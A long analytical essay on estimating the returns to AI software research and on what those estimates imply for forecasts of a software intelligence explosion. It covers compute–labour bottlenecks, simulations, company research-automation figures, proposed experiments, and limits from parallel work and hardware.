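In a comment on Davidson's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that strong complementarity between compute and research labour doesn't fit the field's history. He estimated that experimental compute had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, while research labour had grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute.

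The general formula implies that if σ is 0.71 and compute per researcher rises 10,000-fold, the ratio of spending on compute to spending on labour should fall by a factor of 40. A field that spent equally on both in 2012 would now spend about 2% of its budget on compute. OpenAI spends between 59% and 75% on compute. A field that now spends two thirds of its budget on compute would have had to spend about 99% on it in 2012.

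Another commenter objected that Greenblatt had compared quantities without considering prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. That criticism of the quantity comparison is fair, but budget shares also take prices into account, and they still don't fit a σ of 0.71. Compute and labour could still be complements if researchers had become thousands of times more productive for reasons unrelated to compute, but that seems unlikely.

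Davidson accepted the argument against the simple version of the bottleneck but thought it much weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, which predicts a large and growing compute budget. The number of such experiments hasn't risen by orders of magnitude. Davidson guessed that effective labour, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits, had grown perhaps tenfold. With a σ of 0.71, a tenfold rise in labour per experiment would raise the ratio of spending on experiments to spending on labour by a factor of 2.5, taking experiments from, say, 45% of spending to 67%.

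Greenblatt's other argument applies to both versions. He imagines a company with OpenAI's compute whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He expects this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly. It would be a strange coincidence if better and faster researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson thinks this is probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one. Researchers at AI companies already say they want more compute, so experiments limit them today, whereas the slow company might not be able to use all its compute.

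Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because a maximum speed-up below 10 seems implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. In that range, the bottleneck would have little effect until AI labour exceeded human labour by several orders of magnitude. But this assumes a compute share of 0.5. With a share of 0.67, a σ of 0.83 limits the speed-up to 7.4 times, and σ would have to be at least 0.85 to allow 10 and about 0.89 to allow 30. Even at a σ of 1, where there is no ceiling, r would have to be above 3 for progress to keep accelerating with the higher share.

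## Why the uncertainty is large and how to reduce it

In the 2025 estimates, the top of the 90% interval for r is about 3 times the bottom for vision and language models, and 7 times for reinforcement learning. Ho and Whitfill calculated these intervals assuming that the Jones law is correct, that efficiency grew at the published rate, and that papers measure research effort. Each interval then covers the values of r that fit the observed growth, given some chance variation and the chosen priors, including how analysts scale them.

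More data of the same kind would narrow an interval like this without correcting any of the assumptions behind it. For example, if the number of papers grows faster than real research effort, an estimate based on paper counts would still be biased after another decade of data.

### Replacing one series with another

Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 to get an estimate of 1.07. This estimate shows how much the choice of data matters. Its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, a 5.6-fold range.

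With the staff figure fixed, changing the efficiency figure can change r by a factor of 13, which is more than the ratio between the two ends of the interval. The inference-price series grows at 1.17 a year, which gives an r of 1.36. The series that counts only gains independent of scale grows at 0.09 a year, which gives an r of 0.10.

The table combines three efficiency series with three measures of research input, all of which Tadepalli discusses. Growth rates per year are in brackets.

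| Research input | Inference prices (1.17) | Tadepalli's average (0.92) | Gains independent of scale (0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff across the AI sector (0.21) | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| Staff at leading laboratories (0.86) | 1.36 | 1.07 | 0.10 |
| Laboratory staff and compute (1.15) | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Some of these combinations are more plausible than others. The right-hand column leaves out the Transformer, for example, and the top row includes many people who don't work on frontier models. But even the more plausible combinations fall on both sides of 1.

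A wrong law is harder to detect than a wrong data series, because the law can fit any single growth rate. It is also unclear whether estimates of r are too high or too low. Gains that depended on larger training runs make them too high, but Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out post-training and the tools that developers build around a model, and including these would raise r. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

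### Tadepalli's simulation

Tadepalli tried to include more of the uncertainty by treating the growth rates as uncertain too. The calculation also uses a different model of automated research, in which AI systems can do only some research tasks.

In this model, a software intelligence explosion has two conditions. The first is the usual one, that r is above 1, with efficiency measured as the amount of research a unit of compute can do on automated tasks. The second concerns capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all. Because the tasks are complements, those left to humans limit how much AI can speed up research, even with unlimited AI labour. With Tadepalli's central value for substitution between tasks, the limit is 5.9-fold when half the tasks are automated and about 370-fold when 90% are. The capability condition is that this limit more than doubles each time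 cumulative research doubles.

Tadepalli estimated capability growth from METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software rather than compute. Combining this with data on how long research tasks take gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The threshold for an explosion is again 1, so diminishing returns in capability look less likely to prevent one than diminishing returns in efficiency.

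The simulation draws a value for each of six uncertain inputs, checks both conditions, and repeats this 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. If the two were independent, both would hold in about 48%. The actual share is slightly higher because both returns are calculated by dividing by the growth of research input, so slow input growth raises them together.

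The 49% is the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The data are noisy and mostly historical, and the model doesn't cover full automation or AI systems with better research judgement than any human.

The distribution for efficiency growth is probably too narrow as well. Its 95% range, 0.42 to 2.02, comes from averaging the margins of error of Tadepalli's four sources, which ignores how much the sources disagree. One source's estimate, 0.09, is so far below the range that the simulation almost never draws a value near it.

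If each draw instead used a single source, picked with the same weights, the 95% interval for r would widen from 0.45–2.52 to about 0.07–3.1, by a rough calculation. The share of draws above 1 would hardly change, at about 57%, so the simulated chance of meeting the efficiency condition is less sensitive to this choice than the interval is.

### How much each input matters

Tadepalli also calculated how much of the uncertainty would disappear if we learned one input exactly. Each draw scores 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Since 49% of draws score 1, the variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25.

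Learning the growth rate of efficiency would, on average, remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, an explosion never occurs, so no uncertainty remains. In the fastest fifth, it occurs in 85% of draws, which leaves a variance of about 0.13.

Learning the growth of research input would remove 11% of the uncertainty. The other four inputs, which all concern capability or substitution between tasks, would remove no more than 2% each. Learning all five of these inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% would disappear only if we knew both efficiency growth and the other inputs. For example, efficiency growth of 0.9 meets the first condition if research input grows at 0.7 but not if it grows at 1.1.

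If we knew that efficiency grew at exactly 0.92, Tadepalli's range for research input would put r between 0.80 and 1.44. If we knew instead that research input grew at exactly 0.86, the 95% range for r would still run from 0.49 to 2.35.

These percentages depend on the ranges Tadepalli chose. They also can't measure the value of learning whether the model is right, because every draw uses the same model.

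### A yearly record of efficiency

Analysts have only one average growth rate per field, so they have to assume that efficiency grew steadily. An apparent acceleration in AI capabilities progress in April 2024 suggests that it didn't. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates the acceleration at 90%, and METR's time horizon, a separate measure, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Both figures include the effect of growing compute.

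If efficiency growth had sped up by 90% over two years, its growth rate would itself have been growing at about 0.32 a year. With staff growing at 0.85 a year, the growth-rate ratio would then underestimate r by 0.38 if β is 1 and by 0.76 if β is 0.5. The staff-only estimate of 1.29 for OpenAI would correspond to a true r of about 1.7 or 2.0, respectively.

A separate figure for each year would let analysts fit the law without assuming steady growth. It might also help them separate λ from β, which they can do when research input jumps, as it has with the recent surge in AI labour.

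Companies have begun to publish pretraining loss, one measure of output, over time. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded with the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both companies are interested in loss as a possible basis for limiting the pace of AI development, not as a way to estimate r.

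Loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they find better algorithms, so a loss curve alone doesn't show how efficiency changed over time. It could if the companies also published the training compute for each model. Suppose a new model used 4 times the compute of an old one, and the old methods would have needed 40 times the old model's compute to reach the new model's loss. Efficiency would then have risen tenfold. This calculation would still miss improvements in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

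A better series for the feedback loop would track the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score. Outsiders have to infer this from prices, but a company could measure it directly by running its old and new models on the same tasks.

### Separating better data from better algorithms

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now add more than further statistical work on existing data. They propose, for example, measuring how much software progress comes from better training data. Studies of published models can't settle this, because researchers can't control which algorithms and data the developers combined.

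A controlled test would train models on all four combinations of old and new algorithms with old and new data. Suppose the old algorithm with old data needs 100 units of compute to reach a fixed score, and that replacing only the data reduces this to 25, replacing only the algorithm reduces it to 50, and replacing both reduces it to 12.5. Efficiency has then doubled three times, twice because of data and once because of algorithms.

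In this example, an r calculated from the total would be three times the r for algorithms alone. Ho and Whitfill say that a large role for data could make a software intelligence explosion less likely. The role of data matters less where AI systems can produce the data themselves. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding relied on models generating their own attempts and learning from whether they succeeded.

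Real gains would be harder to attribute than those in the example. If the new algorithm works especially well with the new data, replacing both might reduce the requirement to 8 rather than 12.5, and there would be no single correct way to divide the extra gain between the algorithm and the data. Outside researchers also lack access to the companies' training data, so they could run the test only on public datasets.

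### Giving researchers random compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill propose randomising researchers' compute budgets, which would measure compute's contribution to research without inferring it from company spending.

The experiment would need many participants. Suppose 40 teams work on the same problem, and a random half get four times as much compute. Research results vary a lot, so suppose a typical team's results differ from the average by a factor of 2.7 for reasons unrelated to compute. The elasticity, meaning the percentage gain in research from 1% more compute, would then have a standard error of about 0.23. If the true value were 0.67, the 95% interval would typically run from 0.22 to 1.12.

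That interval is too wide to be useful. If λ is 1 and the Cobb–Douglas formula is correct, the bottom of the interval implies that progress on fixed hardware accelerates when r is above 1.3, while the top implies that it never accelerates, whatever the value of r. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 100 teams in each group. A larger difference in budgets would also help, since giving half of the original 40 teams 16 times as much compute would halve the standard error.

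Even a large experiment of this kind wouldn't measure everything in r. Comparing separate teams gives little information about λ, which depends on how much all the teams duplicate each other's work. It also gives little information about β unless the experiment lasts long enough for the easier ideas to run out. The teams would also have to keep their findings to themselves, because a team with little compute could otherwise copy what a team with more compute had discovered.

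### Checking small experiments at large scale

Another proposal is to check whether small experiments show what works in large training runs. Whitfill and Wu's two regressions produced opposite results on substitution because they were based on different assumptions about this.

Researchers could take a set of algorithms ranked using small models and measure their gains again with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much compute. This would show whether the ranking stays the same and whether the gains grow with scale. Knowing how the gains change with scale would also help correct past efficiency figures for gains that came from larger training budgets.

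Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases and may get better at it. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing an idea at frontier scale requires a frontier training run. Only a few companies could do that, and they would have to give up compute they could use for a product.

### What companies published in 2026

AI companies began publishing figures on research automation in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented previously unreported internal data on how AI speeds up the company's research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added figures on how much of the company's research AI systems perform, how well people oversee them, and how the company allocates its compute.

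Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli wanted to use these ratings to measure capability directly, but Anthropic published only the totals. Converting a total into research effort also requires knowing how much more gets done when AI takes over a task.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead compares the hours worked by AI agents and people. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each human workday. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

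An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's. Suppose agents contributed nothing a year earlier and the research staff grew at 0.85. If an agent's workday is worth a tenth of a human's, research labour grew at 0.85 + ln(1.31) = 1.12. If the two are worth the same, it grew at 0.85 + ln(4.1) = 2.26. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, r is 1.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

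OpenAI's other figures suggest that an agent's workday is worth less than a human's, but they don't show how much less. Humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also do very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these activity measures, partly because the work hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

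Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly too. Without separate figures, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from agents and how much from extra compute.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Because the restriction had nothing to do with how promising the research was, it might have revealed the effect of compute if total research compute had changed much. OpenAI's figures show that compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

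### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of AI on progress. METR spent 11 weeks on it and had access to internal performance data, training compute and staffing figures. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

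If the pace of software progress doubled, we could estimate λ from the rise in research input. A twofold rise would suggest a λ of about 1, and a fourfold rise would suggest 0.5. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but we can't work out from that judgement how much research input rose. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

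Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute also speeds up progress. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling the pace would take 3.5 times as much labour with no extra compute, but only twice as much if research compute also doubled. Allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

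METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. This doesn't contradict Tadepalli, whose argument concerns compute for experiments.

According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR has seen no strong diminishing returns so far. β could still be well above zero, because growing research input can hide growing difficulty, as it did for Moore's law.

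### Reporting how companies divide research spending

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among human staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems as researchers. Analysts could then extend the weighted average used for OpenAI to these three inputs.

In an invented example, a company spends 20% of its research budget on staff, 70% on experiments and 10% on AI labour. The three inputs grow at 0.5, 0.8 and 2.3 a year. Research input then grows at

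0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.89

With efficiency growing at 1.79, r is 2.0. An analyst who didn't know about the AI labour would calculate input growth of 0.73 and an r of 2.4. The error would grow as companies spent more on AI labour, so regular reports are more useful than a single one.

The companies would also have to report growth in each input after adjusting for price changes. For example, if spending on AI labour doubles while the cost of a given amount of AI work falls by three quarters, the amount of work rises eightfold.

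Reports on spending would improve only the data on inputs to the calculation. If Tadepalli's decomposition is roughly right, figures on algorithmic efficiency would be more useful, and Chan and colleagues list them as something companies might report. Companies are likely to resist publishing either. Anthropic, for example, said it redacted METR's evidence to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

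Independent auditors might get around this problem by seeing the detailed figures and publishing only growth rates. Anthropic has said it plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have, and to have them monitor measures like the ones it published in September. Access alone may not be enough, since METR could share the main conclusions of its assessment but not most of the evidence for them.

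### Would experiments answer the right question?

Some of the proposed experiments may not be practical. Those at frontier scale are expensive, and existing machine-learning research may already contain much of what the smaller ones would show. Ho and Whitfill themselves don't expect experiments to resolve the uncertainty. Even if an experiment measured r precisely, forecasters would still have to choose a model.

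A sceptic might also prefer to study what prevents AI systems from doing particular research tasks. The systems may learn too slowly from limited data, fail to apply what they know in new situations, or be unable to keep learning on the job. If one of these problems means that humans must still do essential tasks, the returns to the rest of the research matter much less. Tadepalli's capability condition captures part of this objection. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulation's draws, but the simulation assumes that AI systems will keep taking over longer tasks at a predictable rate.

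A further objection is that past returns were measured on human researchers. If AI systems eventually improve some aspect of thinking that humans can't scale up, such as how much they learn from each experiment, decades of data on human research might be of little use for predicting what follows. This argument is strongest for AI systems well beyond human ability. Early in automation, AI systems are likely to work more like a large additional staff under human direction, so the human data would be more relevant. Finding returns below 1 would make an early software intelligence explosion less likely, though it couldn't rule out a later one by more capable systems.

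## Using an estimate in a forecast of AI progress

The estimates of r are based on human researchers whose computing power grew every year. A forecast of a software intelligence explosion needs an r for AI systems working on a fixed stock of hardware, so forecasters adjust the historical figure. They also have to decide how fast progress would be at the start, how quickly it would speed up and where it would stop.

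### Adjusting the figure for vision

In March 2025, Forethought started from the estimate that r is about 1.4 for computer vision. It suggested that post-training and faster ways of running models could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that gains in capability could plausibly double it again, giving a range of roughly 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to 0.5–2 because hardware would no longer be growing. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1.

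Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) has a central estimate of 1.2. It starts from the same figure for vision and makes five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 | Data on efficiency and authors |
| AI gets smarter as well as more numerous (× 2) | 2.8 | Indirect evidence and judgement |
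| Post-training (× 1.45) | 4 | Judgement |
| No growth in compute for experiments (× 0.75) | 3 | Judgement |
| No growth in the scale of hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 | Two measured trends and a judgement about why they differ |
| Returns fall before full automation (− 0.5) | 1.2 | A measured trend and a guess about limits |

To account for smarter AI, Forethought converts gains in training efficiency into an equivalent increase in research labour. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model with the same compute. Forethought estimates how many times the number of AI researchers would have to double to speed up progress as much as the better model would. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so it uses 2. Neither kind of evidence comes from AI systems doing frontier research.

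Forethought lowers r from 4 to 3 to account for compute that stops growing. It keeps the reduction small because the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and companies haven't been able to run more of those over time. But its own model gives labour and compute equal weight in research, so a reduction of a quarter is right only if useful experimental compute has grown a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the two had grown equally fast, r would have fallen to 2 at this step and to about 0.8 after the remaining adjustments.

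The factor of 9/16 is a reduction to account for algorithms that researchers could discover only because they had larger computers. It is the ratio of two doubling times for image classification, both estimated from data. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate nine months. Hernandez and Brown estimate 16 months, using a fixed accuracy level that leaves out gains that appear only at larger scales. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the gap to old networks retrained with modern software, which has nothing to do with the scale of hardware, so the reduction may be too large.

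For the last adjustment, Forethought assumes that software can improve by about ten orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero along the way. An r of 1.7 would then fall by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement, or by about 0.5 if there were three such improvements by 2030. The speed of recent improvement comes from data, but the distance to the limits and the steady fall in r are guesses.

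The final figure is close to the original only because large adjustments nearly cancel. The upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9, and the downward ones multiply it by 0.3. Forethought puts the uncertainty at a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and assumes a log-uniform distribution over that range. This implies a 58% chance that r is above 1. With the same factor-of-three uncertainty, a central value of 1.7 would raise that chance to 74%, and a central value of 0.8 would lower it to about 40%.

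This r already accounts for fixed compute, so it can be compared directly with 1. Applying the Cobb–Douglas correction as well would count the effect of fixed compute twice.

Forethought also estimates r without counting gains in capability. It lowers the vision figure to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by only a factor of two to four. It then raises the figure to between 1 and 2 to account for other savings, such as distillation and storing parameters less precisely. It concludes that r is still fairly likely to be above 1. But this estimate omits the three downward adjustments made in the main one, which would reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. A central estimate above 1 therefore depends on counting smarter AI as extra researchers.

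### From r to a forecast

The August forecast begins when 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company. Each system is as capable as the human and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Forethought guesses that software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. In a survey, five AI researchers gave estimates that imply a factor of 10, or 28 when they considered each source of speed-up separately. A simple economic model gives 15. Forecasters have reason to choose a lower factor, since weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

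Forethought also needs a limit on how much software can improve. It assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, while a human's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24, so matching human learning would be an improvement of four orders of magnitude. Human learning is probably far from the best possible, so Forethought's full range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and it calls this a massive remaining uncertainty.

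It then runs the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In 57% of the runs, software alone produces at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produces at least ten. A year of progress here means the amount that software and compute together have recently produced per year.

At the central values, the initial jump contributes more to this result than r does, because an r close to 1 mostly keeps the initial pace from slowing. An r of 1.2 falls to 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. By a rough calculation, the pace at that point is only about a third higher than just after the jump.

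### How the date depends on r

The effect of r is easier to see in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, which has no initial jump and no limit. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, it gave a tenfold faster pace after about 17 months. Each doubling takes

q = 2^(−(λ − β)) = 2^(−0.39) = 0.76

times as long as the one before, so the first nine take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

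Under this equation, the infinitely many doublings after the ninth would take less than two months altogether. The forecast of tenfold faster progress therefore comes shortly before the equation breaks down.

The same sum works for other values of r above 1:

time until progress is ten times as fast = 4.5 months × 0.9/(1 − q)

The table holds β at 1.01 and varies λ. The highest and lowest values of r are the ends of the 90% interval for vision in the 2025 estimates.

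| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.09 | 0.46 | 8 months | 8-fold |
| 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.10 | 0.93 | 5 years | 8 billion-fold |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 10 years | 6 × 10^19-fold |
| 1 | 1 | never | – |
| 0.73 | 1.21 | never | – |

One published interval is therefore consistent with anything from a tenfold acceleration within eight months to no acceleration. At an r of 0.73, progress would slow to half its initial speed after 21 months, even though efficiency would have risen about 12-fold.

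Values slightly above 1 are hard to distinguish from 1 in practice. At a value of 1.05, efficiency would have to rise by almost 20 orders of magnitude before progress became ten times as fast, which exceeds the top of Forethought's range for the limits of software.

The starting pace also matters, because halving the first doubling time halves every time in the table. The 4.5-month figure describes research done mainly by humans, but Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems. If automation immediately made progress eight times as fast, a further tenfold acceleration would take about two months instead of 17. All these figures assume full automation, but Tadepalli's model of partial automation adds a separate condition on capability.

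### Waiting times when r may be close to 1

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how this uncertainty affects the date when efficiency becomes infinite in the equation. They fitted a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to the interval for vision and kept β at 1.01. This gave a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Overall, the chance of reaching that point is 37% within 17.3 months and 63% within five years, and the chance of never reaching it is 26%.

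The average wait is infinite, even among cases where r is above 1 and the date is certain to come. The wait is inversely proportional to λ − β. With the starting pace used here, it is about 17 months if λ − β is 0.39, 14 years if it is 0.039 and 139 years if it is 0.0039. Each range of values ten times smaller is about a tenth as likely but makes the wait ten times as long, so each adds about the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many such ranges as r approaches 1.

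A forecaster with this kind of uncertainty can still give a median date or the probability of an explosion by a certain year, but an average date would be meaningless. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts.

They also modeled luck by having improvements arrive at random times. An explosion in this model is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but luck can change its date considerably. If r is exactly 1.39 and each new idea doubles efficiency, the 90% range for the wait is 10 to 32 months. Smaller, more frequent ideas would narrow this range because good and bad luck would average out. Unlike uncertainty about r, luck alone rarely produces extremely long waits.

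### Limits on parallel work

Ho and Whitfill object that the Jones law sets no limit on how much parallel work can speed up progress. Suppose AI suddenly gives a company a thousand times as much research labour, with everything else unchanged. If λ is 1.40, progress becomes about 16,000 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take 4.5 months takes 12 minutes. Even if λ is 0.4, the same doubling takes only nine days. No field in the data has gained a thousand times as many researchers overnight, so the estimates of r don't test these predictions.

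Trammell's alternative equation does include a limit on parallel work. In the conventional model, past growth rates are enough to determine whether the feedback loop explodes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that such a limit adds another parameter, so past growth rates are no longer enough.

For example, suppose efficiency can never double in less than a month, however large the workforce. In the calculation with an r of 1.39, doubling times would shorten for about 15 months until they reached this minimum. Progress would then continue at 4.5 times today's pace and never reach ten times. If the minimum lengthened as software improved, progress would eventually slow despite an r above 1. Past data might contain no sign of such a limit, because human research teams may have been too small to reach it.

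### Many weak researchers and a few strong ones

Chan and colleagues count a doubling of training efficiency as a doubling of the number of researchers. If a doubling of efficiency is instead equivalent to k doublings of the workforce, research labour is proportional to A^k, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(kλ − β). Progress then accelerates only if k × r is above 1.

If k is 2, Forethought's value, progress becomes ten times faster in about six months instead of 17. If k is 0.5, progress slows, with each doubling taking 24% longer than the last. A given percentage error in k therefore affects the threshold as much as the same percentage error in r, but analysts have much less evidence about k.

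A single value of k may not be enough either. If some problems need one exceptionally good researcher, a gain in capability could be worth far more than two doublings of the workforce. Once AI systems can solve those problems, further gains might be worth less.

The choice of scale can hide this difficulty. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the same progress can accelerate on one scale of capability but not on the logarithm of that scale. A forecaster therefore has to translate a benchmark into how much research an AI system can do, because picking a benchmark that rises quickly doesn't settle the matter.

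### Physical limits and delays

r can't stay above 1 forever, because a fixed stock of hardware can do only so much. Suppose the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of Forethought's range, and r falls steadily from 1.39 to zero as efficiency approaches it. With λ at 1.40 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress would peak at about five times today's pace after roughly 21 months. It would never become ten times as fast. Forethought acknowledges that returns could instead fall much earlier, or stay near their present level until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

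Companies may need months to train and deploy a system that uses the latest improvements, which delays the feedback loop. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay keeps efficiency finite at every date in their model, whatever the value of r. Progress can still accelerate enormously. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the total number of efficiency doublings would eventually double about every six months.

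Ord reaches a similar conclusion by treating improvements as separate trips around a feedback loop. Capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the time for each trip shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. More plausibly, progress speeds up as AI shortens each trip, settles into fast exponential growth once the trips can't get any shorter, and finally levels off near a limit.

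Companies could shorten training by giving up some of the gain in capability. For example, Forethought suggests using a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train three times as fast, which leaves a tenfold gain for a better model. When it added this trade-off to the August forecast, the reported probabilities changed by at most two percentage points.

Forecasts also depend on what the automated researchers work on. Li and colleagues calculate that moving a constant share of them from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety, only delays an explosion. Moving a rising share could prevent it. With an r of 1.39, growth would stay exponential if 47% of the workforce were diverted when capability is ten times today's level, and 85% when it is a thousand times.

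Readers comparing these papers need to check the notation, because Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for λ/β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, and both are about 1.39 when λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. But when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

Ord also shows that returns observed over a limited period can't show whether growth would eventually become infinite, because different equations can match the same history and then diverge. If r is above 1 for automated research, progress would accelerate at first, but past data can't show how long the acceleration would last.
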